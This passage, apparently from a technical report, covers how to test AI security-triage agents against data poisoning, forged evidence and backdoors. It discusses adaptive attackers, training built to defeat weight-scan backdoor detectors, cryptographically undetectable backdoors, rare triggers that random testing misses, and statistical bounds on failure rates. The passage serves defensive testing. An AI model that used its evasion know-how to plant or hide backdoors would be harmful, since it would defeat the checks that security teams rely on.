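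The simplest of the five common designs, which made a few searches and gave its verdict in one pass, missed the fewest attacks. A design that wrote and answered its own checking questions used more than six times as many tokens and missed more attacks.

Many of the errors occur because agents treat an empty search as a sign of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An intruder who deletes or delays logs could also cause empty searches, so a paired test should include missing records as well as false ones.

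Self-review made the agents' verdicts less accurate overall. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. The design with checking questions corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, although closing is the riskier decision.

In the paper's own design, which missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A challenger then sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. A judge makes the decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. To find out which part helped, the researchers removed parts of it and tested each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks. These counts follow from the precision and recall they report:

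| Version | Attack alerts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 4 | 5 |
| First agent, challenger decides | 3 | 9 |
| First agent and judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The first agent alone missed no more attacks than the full design, so most of the reduction in missed attacks probably came from how the first agent gathers evidence, including its instruction to treat a search that returns nothing as a gap in the evidence. The challenger and judge mainly reduced false alarms. In the full test, the judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of which would have escalated harmless alerts. Removing the judge changed the F1 score by a statistically significant amount, but removing only the challenger did not.

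An independent challenger might still help against poisoning, but it reads the same evidence as the first agent. In a second scenario, the design missed one attack because the first agent's search was too narrow and both the challenger and the judge accepted the result. A false record could mislead all three in the same way.

### Rehearsing enforcement

A test replica needs the agent's real permissions and playbooks but no connection to live systems. Testers forge evidence against a harmless server, use up the daily cap on isolations, and supply a false explanation for a fault. They then count the agent's harmful actions and check that protected assets stayed online. The test should also include real attacks, because otherwise an agent that never acts would pass.

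Testers need to time detection and repair separately. If an agent isolates 30 machines, people take two hours to notice, and restoring the machines takes another three, the company loses 150 machine-hours. Noticing after half an hour would reduce the loss to 105, but most of that would still come from the slow restoration. Actually running the agent's commands also exposes faults that don't appear in a simulation. Nyberg and colleagues used an exercise network and found that a block could cut off the alerts needed to check it.

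### Why test attackers must adapt

Testing against a fixed list of known attacks mostly measures whether the defender has seen the list. In Canale's triage tests, fixed instructions almost never fooled the models, but an attacker that rewrote its cover stories after each verdict succeeded much more often.

Tools for finding backdoors can also fail against attackers who plan for them. The weight scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* worked on every ordinary backdoor but succeeded in 0 of 16 cases against an attacker who had designed the training to defeat it. Attackers in a test should therefore know the defence and see some result of each attempt. The test should also set a stated limit on attempts so that teams can compare tests.

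### Attack types kept out of tuning

The tests also need attack types that played no part in tuning the system. Canale wrote 16 attack types before tuning the rules and 10 afterwards. The complete pipeline found 88% of attacks of the earlier types but only 17% of attacks of the later types. Some of the later types may be harder to detect, which could explain part of the gap.

Overall recall depends largely on the mix of attack types. Recall across all 209 attacks was 61% because 39% of them were of the later types. If only 10% had been of the later types, the same pipeline's recall would have been about 81%. Test reports should therefore give separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

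A team can use a held-out attack type only once to test how its system handles unfamiliar attacks. After noticing that the pipeline missed bulk data theft through a single log, Canale added baselines that found 29 of 39 such attacks. Canale describes this as a targeted fix, and the result is not evidence of how well the pipeline would detect the next unfamiliar attack. Likewise, a team that tunes its poison filters on one kind of trigger should test them on another.

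### Simulated analysts

Replacing the language model with a simulator during tests can give misleading results. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier research on prompt injection and compared it with GPT-4o-mini under the same 48 conditions. For labelling without defences, the simulator predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time, but they never worked on GPT-4o-mini.

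The simulator predicted 95% for imitated structure in undefended summaries, and the real figure was 96%. But its predictions were off by 22 to 30 percentage points on average, depending on the task. A team that relied on it would have concentrated on a weak attack. Teams can use simulators to choose what to test, but they have to measure the results on the model and version they will use.

### No failures in 25 trials

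Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict in Canale's first three worlds. If each attack has the same probability *p* of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of no losses in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The model missed no attacks in 25 trials, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 11.3%, or about one attack in nine (exact 95% upper bound). It then missed four attacks across three new worlds.

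Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many trials. *R-BED* (2026) calculates that it takes 29 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Comparing two versions takes even more. Kaur estimates that a test needs about 3,700 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Near-copies of a test add less information than independent tests. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests made from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 300 tests, 25 from each of 12 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur also counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if the attacker made a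 hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

### Why random testing misses rare triggers

These bounds apply to events like those in the test, but attackers don't choose triggers at random. Suppose a backdoor hides attacks from one service account, which appears in one of every 10,000 attack alerts. A random sample of 1,000 attack alerts has only a 9.5% chance of including that account, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000. Testers would find the account quickly by swapping identities in the alerts, but this wouldn't help them find a trigger that is a particular string of eight letters, for which there are about 209 billion possibilities.

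Testers can use statistics to estimate the risk of unfamiliar failures in ordinary use. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 randomly chosen investigations, the standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next investigation shows a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid as testing continues. Neither figure covers failures caused by a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use.

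*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows a theoretical limit to adversarial testing. A malicious trainer can use digital signatures to build a backdoor so that testers without the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This is more relevant to downloaded models than to attackers who only add samples to a dataset, because the trainer controls the finished model.

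Language models sometimes reveal their backdoor triggers because they memorise training text. According to Matsuoka, a Microsoft scanner that exploits this detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Because so few clean models were tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% by the formula above. The approach is also less promising for broader triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor tied to a topic. Only one text was related to the topic, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

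### When to retest

A test result applies to one combination of model, data, rules and permissions. When one of these changes, the team can repeat the tests most likely to be affected:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Planted poison, identity swaps, paired investigations |
| New data source | Drift replay, paired investigations with false text in the new fields |
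| New exception | Stored attacks with and without the exception |
| New permission | Enforcement rehearsal |

An agent needs testing when it gains a new permission, even if the model's verdicts stay the same, because an old mistake can now do more damage. Vendors may update a hosted model when the customer has changed nothing, so some tests should run on a schedule.

Canale suggests a nightly test on simulated attacks. In a trial on a newly generated world, every main measure stayed within three standard deviations of its reference value. A nightly test can catch a broken log feed or a large drop in recall, but it is usually too small to detect a modest increase in missed attacks. Gemini 4 can give different answers to the same input, so testers should rerun the input several times before treating a changed verdict as a sign of poisoning.
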